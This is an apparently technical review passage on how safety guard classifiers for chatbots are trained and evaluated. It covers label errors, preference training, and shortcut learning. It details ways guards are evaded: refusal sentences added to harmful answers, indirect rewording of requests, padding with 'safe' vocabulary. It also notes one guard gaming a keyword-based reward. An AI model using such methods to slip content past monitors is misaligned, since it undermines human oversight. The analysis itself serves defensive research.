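Agreement between judges is clearly informative, but 6.6% of the answers that all three passed still had an "unsafe" label. Some of the disagreement arises because Qwen3Guard can process only the text, not the image.

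Five people then assigned levels to 600 examples. Their most common choice matched the dataset's label exactly for 52.5% of the examples and was within one level of it for 83.8%. A guard trained on the dataset matched people better than the dataset's labels did, with 59.8% exact agreement. Training on many examples can average out errors that point in different directions, but not an error that all the judges share.

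### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

When a test label is wrong, a classifier that gives the right verdict is marked wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, argues that this happens often. The smaller of its two classifiers missed 9.5% of harmful requests on English test sets and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The company reviewed 1,420 apparent failures against its own constitution, from which it had generated the training data. It attributed 731 to wrong test labels and 648 to real errors, and judged 41 ambiguous. With the labels corrected, the smaller classifier's F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3, and the share of harmful requests it missed fell to 3.1%.

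Some of the corrections are hard to dispute. For example, requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination were labelled "harmful" in the test sets. But the corrections came from a company that was judging its own guard model's errors against its own policy, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

The team blamed the label for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms, which suggests that annotators tend to label borderline texts as harmful. However, the same pattern would appear if Astroware's policy were more permissive than the policies behind the test sets. Some texts labelled harmful would then count as harmless, while texts labelled harmless would usually stay that way. Astroware's policy does seem more permissive than some in at least one respect. It doesn't count abuse directed at a chatbot as harmful, because the user isn't requesting anything. Some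 of the 731 "wrong" labels may therefore be right under the policy that the annotators used.

The team reviewed only cases the guard had failed, so its corrections could only raise the score. It did not look for cases where the guard made the same mistake as the label and gained points it didn't deserve. The corrected scores may therefore be too high, although the team calls them a conservative lower bound because it did not review every failure. The team also did not correct the scores of rival guards, so it is unfair to compare them with the 95.3. An independent review of a random sample, including texts the guard apparently got right, would be much more convincing.

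### How label errors limit test scores

If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect guard disagrees with every wrong label and scores 90%. A guard that scores 95% on that test must have reproduced some of the mistakes, perhaps because its training labels came from the same source. If the guard's errors are independent of the label errors, its expected score is:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

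Here a is the guard's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. If e is 10%, a guard with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86% and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, so the measured gap is four points when the true gap is five.

Label errors can lower F1 far more when harmful texts are rare. If 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, and 10% of the harmful and 10% of the harmless texts are mislabelled, the test set has 180 texts labelled "harmful", of which 90 are harmful. A perfect guard flags all 100 harmful texts, but 10 of them are labelled harmless, so its measured precision is 90%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.64.

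Wrong labels can also make one classifier look better than another when the two are equally accurate. If classifiers A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 texts, and A matches the label on 60 of these and B on 40, A leads by two percentage points overall, because they score the same on the other 900. But if ten of the 60 labels in A's favour are wrong, correcting them, just 1% of the test set, leaves the two tied at 50 matches each. Texts on which good classifiers disagree are also likely to be the ones with doubtful labels, so a two-point lead may well not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

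### Several annotators, a borderline class or a clearer policy

Having several people label each text reduces random errors and shows which texts they disagree on. Developers can then train on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. If three of five annotators choose "unsafe", the target probability can be 0.6 instead of 1, so that the classifier is not trained to be more certain than the annotators were.

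A borderline class is a simpler way to keep this information. Qwen3Guard has one, labelled "controversial", and so does another guard, DT-Guard. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, moving from two levels to five improved the guard more than any later refinement to training.

If annotators disagree because the policy doesn't cover a case, the lasting solution is to extend the policy. A sentence saying whether a chatbot may change the subject would save annotators like Ben from guessing, though someone would have to relabel the old examples. Written guidance doesn't prevent all disagreement, however. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix had definitions of the harm categories and practised on 30 shared requests, but their agreement was still only moderate.

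A cheaper option is to discard every text with conflicting labels. Wang and colleagues did this with images, keeping only those on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o agreed. The remaining labels are cleaner, but filtering arguably removes the examples most useful for training a guard. A guard learns little from easy examples, and users will still send borderline requests. Filtering a test set this way also raises scores without improving any guard.

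Forcing a disputed text into "safe" or "unsafe" may just teach the classifier an arbitrary label. Wang and colleagues instead kept disputed requests and answers and labelled them as disputed, which seems better when nobody has settled what the policy should be.

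## What does preference data add to labels?

A label records the right verdict for a text, while a preference pair records which of two outputs for the same text is better. Chatbot developers like pairs because people can often say which of two summaries they prefer without being able to write a good one. But for a guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", a pair contains no more information than a label. Pairs can contain more when the model also writes out its reasoning, although the measured gains have been small so far.

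### The DPO loss

The usual way to train guards on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

- π(chosen) and π(rejected) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred output and to the other one, for the same input.
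- π_ref stands for the same probabilities in the reference model, a copy that stays fixed throughout training. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less likely an output has become relative to that copy.
- β sets the scale. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to reach the same loss.
- σ and −ln work as they do in supervised fine-tuning, so the loss shrinks as the chosen output gains on the rejected one.

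The formula comes from an older method with two steps. Developers first trained a reward model to score outputs, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is σ(reward of A − reward of B). They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to get high scores without drifting far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the model with the best balance between score and drift satisfies:

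reward = β × ln(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the input

Both outputs in a pair have the same input, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, and developers can train on the pairs without a reward model.

### Pairs of one-word verdicts

Suppose a guard has two possible outputs and gives "unsafe" a probability of p. Its log-odds are s = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a harmful request, the chosen output is "unsafe" and the rejected one is "safe", so the expression in square brackets becomes:

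ln(p / p_ref) − ln((1 − p) / (1 − p_ref)) = s − s_ref

and the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × (s − s_ref))

This is a logistic loss on the change in log-odds since training began. For a harmless request, the sign of the change flips. The cross-entropy loss in supervised fine-tuning is −ln σ(s) in the same notation, so DPO adds a starting point and a scale. It doesn't add information about the text. Anyone who has the label can write the pair by putting the opposite verdict second, and anyone who has the pair can read off the label. Both contain one bit. (With a third verdict such as "controversial", a pair could also record which of two wrong verdicts is worse.)

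The two losses do emphasise different examples. Take two harmful requests, one to which the guard gives the correct verdict a probability of 12% and one where it gives 95%, and suppose that training raises the log-odds of both by 1.99. With β at 0.3, the losses change as follows:

| Probability of the correct verdict | Cross-entropy loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12% → 50% | 2.12 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.44 |
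| 95% → 99.3% | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.69 → 0.44 |

Cross-entropy rewards the first change far more than the second, but DPO rewards them equally because it only measures movement from the reference. At the start of training, DPO therefore weights verdicts that the guard already gets right as heavily as its mistakes. This is a good reason to choose the examples carefully, as was done for the guards described below.

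Another option is to apply preference training to a model other than the guard. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard for Chinese text by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, starting from 405,007 examples, and uses a variant of DPO to train a second model that writes extra examples. The second model learns to prefer texts that the guard misclassified to texts that it classified correctly, so the preference pairs record which texts the current guard gets wrong, information that the labels don't contain. However, a rewritten text may no longer fit its original label. A guard verdict counted as an error would then be correct, and the pair would reward the second model for producing a mislabelled example.

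CHILLGuard has an F1 of 89.8 on its team's own test set, compared with about 77 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in policy, because Yu and colleagues based their policy on Chinese regulations, with categories such as violations of core socialist values.

### Pairs that include reasoning

When a guard writes a few sentences before its verdict, a preference pair can distinguish between two outputs with the same verdict, which a "safe" or "unsafe" label can't. Ferrao and colleagues trained a guard to write a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve before giving its verdict. The students who relabelled part of WildGuardMix had also written such a sentence for each request. In some pairs, both outputs had the correct verdict, but the rejected one misdescribed the user's aim.

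Most developers use a cheaper method. They have the guard write several outputs for each training example, count those whose final verdict matches the label as correct, and pair them with incorrect ones. These pairs involve no human judgement beyond the label, but they let training lower the probability of specific reasoning that led to a wrong verdict. However, bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict also counts as correct, so training makes it more likely.

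Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, use this method. They started with 127,544 labelled examples from four public datasets, including WildGuard's, and had GPT-4o write reasoning that led to each known label. After supervised fine-tuning on this reasoning, they sampled several outputs from the guard for each example and kept only the examples with both correct and incorrect outputs, which they call hard samples. Three more guards, trained on different parts of the data, supplied extra hard samples. For each one, the team paired a random correct output with a random incorrect output and multiplied the DPO loss by a weight:

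α = 1 + Norm(incorrect outputs − correct outputs, γ)

Norm rescales the difference to lie between −γ and γ. With γ at 0.2, an example that the guard usually gets wrong has a weight of up to 1.2, and one that it usually gets right has a weight as low as 0.8. The hardest examples count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest. Choosing the hard samples probably matters more than weighting them, since the examples left out have a weight of zero.

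The team tested guards of three sizes on harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The average F1 scores were:

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard labels only | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels from all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| All four datasets with reasoning | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, then DPO on hard samples | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

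Most of the improvement comes from training on written reasoning, and DPO adds less than one point at every size. For the smallest guard, DPO lowered F1 on harmful requests from 78.6 to 77.2, but the average rose, mainly because the guard got better at recognising refusals.

For the largest guard, the contribution of reasoning is also less certain than it looks. That guard scores 16 points higher than the one trained on all four sets of labels, but only 4.5 points higher than the one trained on WildGuard's labels alone. Liu, Gao and colleagues describe those two baselines as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap between them.

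It is also unclear how much of the last point is due to preferences. The DPO stage included the supervised loss as well, with a weight of 2, to stop the model from collapsing, so some of the gain may come from more supervised training. Writing out the reasoning also slows classification. The largest guard produces about 260 tokens per text instead of 17 and takes 36 milliseconds instead of 14.

### Sorting examples by repeated sampling

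GuardReasoner's DPO stage ignores examples that the guard gets wrong every time. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately. Its guard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, is trained on reasoning but outputs only labels when deployed, which keeps it fast. Each of the 811,897 training examples has the user's intent, a harm category, a verdict and reasoning written by a language model.

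Using the reasoning for every example lowered average F1 from 0.856 to 0.828. The team attributes the drop to the guard learning to rely on sentences it would not write in use. Using the reasoning for all the borderline examples and half of the others gave an average F1 of 0.860.

The team then sampled three outputs from this guard for each training example and sorted the examples by the results:

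- If all three verdicts were right, the team left the example out of further training.
- If all three were wrong, the example went into another round of supervised fine-tuning, with the correct reasoning and verdict as the target. The guard had produced no correct output for DPO to prefer.
- If one or two were right, the team used DPO, with the guard's correct outputs as the preferred ones and its incorrect outputs as the rejected ones.

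Supervised fine-tuning is a sensible choice for examples that the guard always gets wrong, but DPO was also possible. The dataset already contained correct reasoning for these examples, which the team could have used as the preferred output, much as Ferrao and colleagues used the students' own descriptions. Supervised fine-tuning is still more direct because it raises the probability of the correct output, while DPO can lower its loss just by making the rejected output less likely.

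The scores after each stage were as follows. SORRY-Bench is a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse.

| Test | Before sorting | After supervised correction | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 17 tests | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.878 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| XSTest requests | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |

(The overall average gives equal weight to the average for requests and the average for answers.)

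The small overall gain from supervised correction combines a large rise on SORRY-Bench with falls of six or seven points on XSTest and ToxicChat. This is roughly what would happen if the guard had started flagging more of everything. DPO then improved results on all three sets, which a change in strictness alone would not easily explain, but it recovered only part of the earlier losses on XSTest and ToxicChat.

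These gains in benchmark averages are small, and the developers measured them themselves. The experiment also lacks an obvious control: supervised fine-tuning on the same examples used for DPO. Without it, we can't tell whether the extra 0.014 came from the preference loss or from further training on well-chosen examples.

### What three wrong answers prove

Liu, Miao and colleagues describe the supervised stage as "capability repair", which implies that a guard that fails three times lacks the ability to judge the text. But three samples are too few to support that. If the guard gives the right verdict 30% of the time, the probability of three wrong verdicts in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

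| Chance of a right verdict | All three wrong | One or two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 63.0% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% |

With three samples per text, the "always wrong" group will include many texts that the guard sometimes judges correctly, and about half of the texts that it gets right 80% of the time will not count as mastered. A guard that is right 63% of the time still fails three times in a row in about 5% of cases. Ten samples would sort the texts much better, since a guard with a 30% success rate would fail all ten only 2.8% of the time, although no number of failures can prove that the success rate is zero.

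Sorting a text into the wrong group does little harm, because the text still receives some form of training towards the correct verdict. Such mistakes matter more if someone uses the groups to explain the failures. Three wrong verdicts may mean that the label is wrong, in which case the team's extra supervised training reinforces the error. Sampled verdicts also can't show whether the guard's activations represented the harmful content, so they can't distinguish a representation failure from other misses.

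### The same training can make one model stricter and another looser

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) applied DPO to language models that answer questions in Arabic. The models faced a trade-off similar to a guard's, since they had to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The DPO data had 10,000 pairs in which a refusal was ranked above a harmful answer. In the main comparison, it also had 10,000 pairs in which a helpful answer was ranked above a refusal. Before DPO, each model had already had supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and helpful answers.

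| Model | Harmless requests refused, before → after DPO | Harmful requests refused, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

Llama became stricter and the two Qwen models became more permissive. ALLaM refused fewer harmful requests and got almost nothing in return. (The study also covers a fifth model, Fanar, but has no direct measurement for it after this form of DPO.)

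Each figure after DPO comes from a single training run, and Zbib and colleagues found that results can vary widely between runs. With a different set of harmless pairs, two runs of Llama that differed in the nominal order of the training data refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless requests. An automatic judge identified the refusals, and it was right 88.7% of the time in an audit of 300 answers, so its errors are too few to explain the 45-point gap.

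If a guard outputs a score, its operator can make it stricter or more permissive without DPO by moving the threshold. After DPO, F1 at a fixed threshold can rise because the scores have shifted or because the guard has become better at separating harmful content from safe content. Developers who claim the second should also report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC.

### DPO compared with reinforcement learning

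GuardReasoner used DPO after supervised fine-tuning, but several recent guards use reinforcement learning at that stage instead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) argues for reinforcement learning because complicated policies whose rules depend on context are hard to convey through prompts and supervised fine-tuning. The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The guard generates several outputs for the same text, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. GuardReasoner's DPO training relied on pairs that its developers collected beforehand, while GRPO keeps producing new outputs as the guard changes. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which covers images, video and audio as well as text, selects hard samples as GuardReasoner did, but trains on them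 with GRPO.

Ferrao and colleagues compared the methods on the same 1,275 requests, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are average F1 on five public test sets:

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on intent and verdict | 0.792 |
| DPO, rejected output has the wrong verdict | 0.812 |
| DPO, rejected output has the right verdict but the wrong intent | 0.809 |
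| GRPO, reward for the right verdict | 0.818 |
| GRPO, reward for the right verdict and intent | 0.836 |

The DPO scores come from selected runs. The team generated ten sets of candidate outputs, trained a guard on each, and chose the one that did best on separate validation data. That is a legitimate way to choose a guard, but the average over all ten was only 0.795 for pairs with wrong verdicts and 0.786 for pairs with wrong intents, so a typical DPO run did about as well as supervised fine-tuning or slightly worse. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.010 for the pairs with wrong verdicts, which makes DT-Guard's gain of 0.014 look less impressive, although its much larger training set may make its results more stable.

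GRPO's lead may not be due to the algorithm alone, because the GRPO guards, unlike the DPO guards, wrote out their reasoning before stating the intent and verdict. The best GRPO guard took 25 milliseconds per request, compared with 5.5 for DPO. The reward for intent also required a larger language model to compare each description with the student's. On 100 test examples, this judge matched an expert's decisions 74% of the time, while two people agreed 80% of the time.

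DPO and GRPO tended to correct different errors. For 66% to 73% of the texts in three sets that the supervised guard had misclassified, at least one of the two DPO guards or the GRPO guard gave the right verdict. These combined figures overstate what any single guard achieved and leave out any new errors the guards introduced. In several of the false alarms that GRPO corrected, the supervised guard had correctly described the user's harmless aim but still given the wrong verdict.

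Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at content moderation. *CARO* (2026) reports that GRPO lowered the F1 of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.3 to 69.1, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 84.2 on the same task.

The choice of reward matters because a guard that consults a library of written policies can look up the wrong policy and still reach the right verdict, and a verdict label would not reveal the mistake. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents with a separate reward for choosing the right policy. GRPO raised the guard's score for that choice from about 94.4% to 98.5%.

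A poorly designed reward can make a guard model worse. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) found that heavy supervised fine-tuning made a guard too quick to flag harmless texts, and followed it with GRPO on separate data. But when the reward for an explanation depended on matching keywords, the guard could score well even if it labelled a text "harmful" while explaining why it was harmless.

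## Which shortcuts do guards learn from correct labels, and can better data remove them?

A guard can learn the wrong rule from a dataset that has no labelling errors. Suppose that all the harmful requests in the training data are commands, such as "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour", and all the harmless ones are questions, such as "How do I get moss off a roof?" The guard can match every label by checking for a question mark. The question mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but does not make content harmful or harmless. A guard that relied on it would get a perfect score on test data built in the same way, but would let through harmful requests phrased as questions.

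Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training doesn't simply prefer the real difference, using a model small enough to solve by hand. Applied to a guard, it works like this. Each text has two features: r, which measures how harmful its content is, and s, which measures how much it sounds like a command. Both average +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The guard predicts the label (+1 or −1) from a weighted sum, a × r + b × s, and training looks for the weights with the smallest squared error. Those weights satisfy two equations:

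2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1

The 2 is the variance of each feature (1 from the noise and 1 from the gap between the labels), and the cross terms appear because r and s tend to rise and fall together. The solution is a = b = 1/3, so the guard relies on style as much as on content, because the two can't be distinguished using this data. If someone writes harmful content in the harmless style, r averages +1 and s averages −1, so the score averages zero and the guard does no better than chance.

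### Question words and commands

The question-mark example is not far from the truth. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched the training data of the WildGuard model for words that go with one label. They gave each word w and label y a score called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together, and the second is how much the word raises the chance of the label. If half the texts are harmless and 90% of question marks occur in harmless ones, the second factor is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. A rare word with the same skew gets a much lower score because its first factor is small. The question mark and words such as "what" and "how" ranked near the top for "safe", and harmful requests were more often commands.

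To test whether guards had learned this, the team strung together random selections of words associated with the "harmful" label. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard flagged more of these meaningless strings as they got longer, which did not happen in the same way with words chosen at random. The team also raised the share of "safe" words in 683 harmful requests without changing what was being requested. NemoGuard then missed up to 135 of them and WildGuard up to 20. Based on their recall on the same test set, they would have missed about 40 and 5, respectively, without the added "safe" wording.

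Both guards respond to these words, but WildGuard clearly does more than count them. The harmful requests in XSTest, the test set that includes the Python question, are mostly phrased as questions. On average, 36% of their words are associated with "safe" in WildGuard's training data and only 14% with "harmful", roughly the reverse of the proportions in the harmful training requests. WildGuard still flags 91.5% of the harmful XSTest requests.

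Tasawong and colleagues also argue that WildGuard raises fewer false alarms when the words in a test set's harmless requests resemble those it trained on. Its precision is 98.4% on XSTest, which has this resemblance, and 39.9% on OR-Bench, which lacks it and consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest, because WildGuard's developers modelled some of their training requests on XSTest, so the model was trained on that kind of text in particular. WildGuard also reaches 92.6% precision on its own test set, even though the harmless requests there contain more "harmful" words than "safe" ones.

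The team then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining. They shuffled the words of each request, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled text's score from the original score. When they corrected for "harmful" words at full strength, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0% and recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for "safe" words lowered precision and raised recall. An operator can also trade precision against recall by moving the threshold, so the results don't show that the guard relied any more on meaning. Tasawong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

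### Refusals and harmful answers

Guards that check a chatbot's answers have a different shortcut to learn. Developers often get harmless answers from a chatbot with safety training, which refuses harmful requests, and harmful answers from a model without it. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted what this does to WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. These are its answers to harmful requests:

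| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 | 10,651 |
| Other answers | 8,341 | 2,294 |

All 10,651 labels may well be correct, since a refusal is normally harmless. But a guard that ignored the content and labelled every refusal "safe" and everything else "unsafe" would match 89% of the labels in this table. On the training data for GuardReasoner, where 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful", the same rule would match 93%.

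The rule fails when an answer refuses a request and also carries it out. The team added short refusals to harmful answers from WildGuard's test set without changing the harmful content. They counted a detection failure when a guard flagged the original answer but passed it with at least one of three refusals added. The detection failure rate is the number of these failures divided by the total number of harmful answers. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that didn't refuse anything.

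| Guard | Failure rate with refusals | With other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8 billion | 5.6% | 5.3% |
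| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard initially flagged only 67% of these answers, so it lost more than half of its correct verdicts. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, adding any extra sentence could have caused most of the failures on this test set. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones of the same family.

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also classify whether an answer is a refusal, so the team could check whether the guards had mistaken the harmful answers for refusals. The refusal label changed too in 62% of WildGuard's failures, but in only 19% of the larger Qwen3Guard's. The guards therefore often labelled an answer harmless while still correctly classifying it as compliance.

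The two Nemotron guards at the bottom of the table were hardly affected. Their training data comes from Aegis 2.0, and Feng and colleagues point to the 5,200 synthetic safe answers that NVIDIA added to it, which include explanations of the harm and offers of other help as well as plain refusals. These answers can't be the full explanation, because they teach a guard that safe answers need not contain a refusal but include no harmful answers that contain one. The guards also differ in their base models and training methods. NemoGuard trained on Aegis 2.0 as well and did badly on the vocabulary test, so the dataset did not protect guards against every shortcut.

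The obvious repair would be to write some harmful answers that contain refusals, label them "unsafe" and retrain. The team instead repaired seven of the finished guards, leaving out the two Nemotron ones. They kept the parameters fixed and gave an on/off switch to each neuron in the MLPs and each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step). They then trained the switches so that:

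1. The components left on reproduce the original guard's verdicts on ordinary refusals and ordinary compliant answers.
2. The components turned off, when run without the others, reproduce the mistaken "safe" verdicts.
3. As few components as possible are off.

Finally, they permanently disabled the second group. The repair used up to 300 examples of the failure and 150 ordinary examples per guard, and disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, a dataset the team had not used for the repair. The guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

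Average F1 on unaltered answers barely changed, but some of the guards became stricter. The small Llama Guard's recall rose from 64% to 77% while its F1 fell slightly, which means its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. A stricter guard is harder to push below its threshold by any means, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to refusals. A failure rate can also fall because a guard gets worse. When the team disabled only neurons in one variant of the repair, WildGuard's failure rate fell to zero because the guard had stopped flagging most harmful answers.

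### Recall on the requests a chatbot would answer

A guard adds little protection when it flags a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, by Sripad Karne of Columbia University, therefore considers only the harmful requests that the chatbot would answer and measures the share of them that the guard flags, called recall on answered requests.

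Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, rewrite them so that each existed in three versions. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version names it plainly in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies it. Two models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and two people who reviewed a sample of 100 agreed that they did in at least 97% of cases. The reviewers usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit, but they were much worse at telling direct from blunt. They put all three in the intended order only about a third of the time, compared with the sixth expected from guessing.

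Google's Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, received each version eight times. It gave at least one answer to 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. People compared 200 of the answers with the original requests and judged nearly all of the answers harmful, which suggests that the indirect requests were not simply milder ones that deserved an answer.

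Four guards then judged the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat:

| Guard | Flagged, all blunt requests | Flagged, all indirect | Indirect and refused by Gemma | Indirect and answered by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

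Each guard flags fewer requests when the wording is indirect, and does worst on the indirect requests that Gemma answers. An ordinary test set of bluntly worded requests would make Llama Guard 3 look excellent. A high AUROC can also mislead. WildGuard's is 0.96 on the indirect requests, but at the threshold used here it misses more than half of those that Gemma answers.

The last two columns contain different requests, so the gap might arise because Gemma answers the less serious ones. To address this, Karne split the requests into eight categories of harm and found that, with the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, although requests can still differ in seriousness within a category. The gap also varies with the chatbot. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in place of Gemma, Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 3.4 times as often as answered ones, but gpt-oss-safeguard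 caught both equally often. The effect of wording is easier to interpret, because it is measured across versions of the same request.

Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Each guard let through between 153 and 321 of these. With a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard would miss 39 instead of 177, but few operators would accept that many false alarms.

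Combining guards helped little, because they tend to miss the same requests. The study also tested monitors that read Gemma's activations, so there were 21 possible pairs in total. No pair beat the best single guard when either member could flag a request and the pair had to stay within the same 1% limit on flagging ordinary prompts. Averaging the two members' scores beat it for only one pair, which missed 133 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single guard.

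### Testing whether bluntness changes the verdict

The rewrites change length as well as directness, so a guard could be reacting to length. The indirect versions have a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct ones. The steering experiment on Qwen3Guard, described briefly in the first section, is an attempt to isolate the cause inside the guard.

For half the requests, Karne subtracted the guard's activations on the indirect version from those on the blunt version and averaged the differences. This gives a direction from indirect to blunt, and an average distance. The next step was to take indirect requests from the other half, all ones that Gemma had answered, and add some fraction of that shift to the guard's activations in eight layers. The table shows how many of these requests the guard then flagged:

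| Fraction of the shift added | Indirect to blunt | The same, with the harm direction removed | Computed from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The "harm direction" is the guard's own version of the harmfulness direction from the first section. After Karne removed the part of the shift that lay along it, the shift hardly changed how harmful requests appeared on that direction, but the guard still flagged many more of them. So bluntness can affect the verdict without acting through the harm direction. However, a guard may represent harm along several directions, and removing one leaves the others.

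The column computed from harmless requests is more informative. These were 450 ordinary prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so the difference between their versions shouldn't contain anything harmful. Yet it pushed the guard towards "unsafe" almost as effectively. The difference may include some hostility as well as directness, because Karne used the same rewriting instructions for harmless and harmful prompts, and these ask for charged language at the blunt level. Either way, the guard seems to treat how a request is phrased as evidence of harm.

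### Matched examples under both labels

If a guard learns a shortcut because a style appears under only one label, the natural remedy is to add examples of that style under the other. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) developed a version of this for film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They regard a feature as spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. A film's genre is spurious, for example, because changing it from horror to romance doesn't make a negative review positive.

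In one study, people edited negative reviews to make them positive and positive reviews to make them negative, changing only what was necessary. Each edited review kept the genre, the plot and most of the wording but had the opposite label. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones, not much better than guessing. After training on both sets, it classified 81.7% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. BERT, a larger pretrained language model, was less affected by the edits even before training on edited reviews.

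The two-feature model from the start of this section explains the improvement. If each text is paired with another that has the same style but the opposite content and label, style appears equally often under both labels. r and s are then no longer correlated, and the equations become 2a = 1 and 2b = 0. The weight on content rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the weight on style falls to zero.

Matched examples can also make a classifier worse. Suppose two features of the content matter, but the editors change only one of them when they flip the label. The other feature then appears equally often under both labels, just as style does, so training sets its weight to zero too. Joshi and He prove that if the edits cover too few of the features that matter, the model can end up worse than if it had been trained without edited examples.

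They also observed this in practice, on a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained only on edits that inserted words correctly classified 79.3% of new examples of that kind, but only 55.0% of examples where the edit added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples classified 69.3% of the negation examples correctly. A guard's training pairs therefore need many kinds of differences between the harmful and harmless examples. If the two always differed by one alarming noun, the guard might learn to look for the noun.

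Hand-editing is slow, too. Kaushik and colleagues found that editing a review took about five minutes, so someone who needs thousands of matched requests will probably have a language model write them.

### What each dataset taught Qwen3Guard

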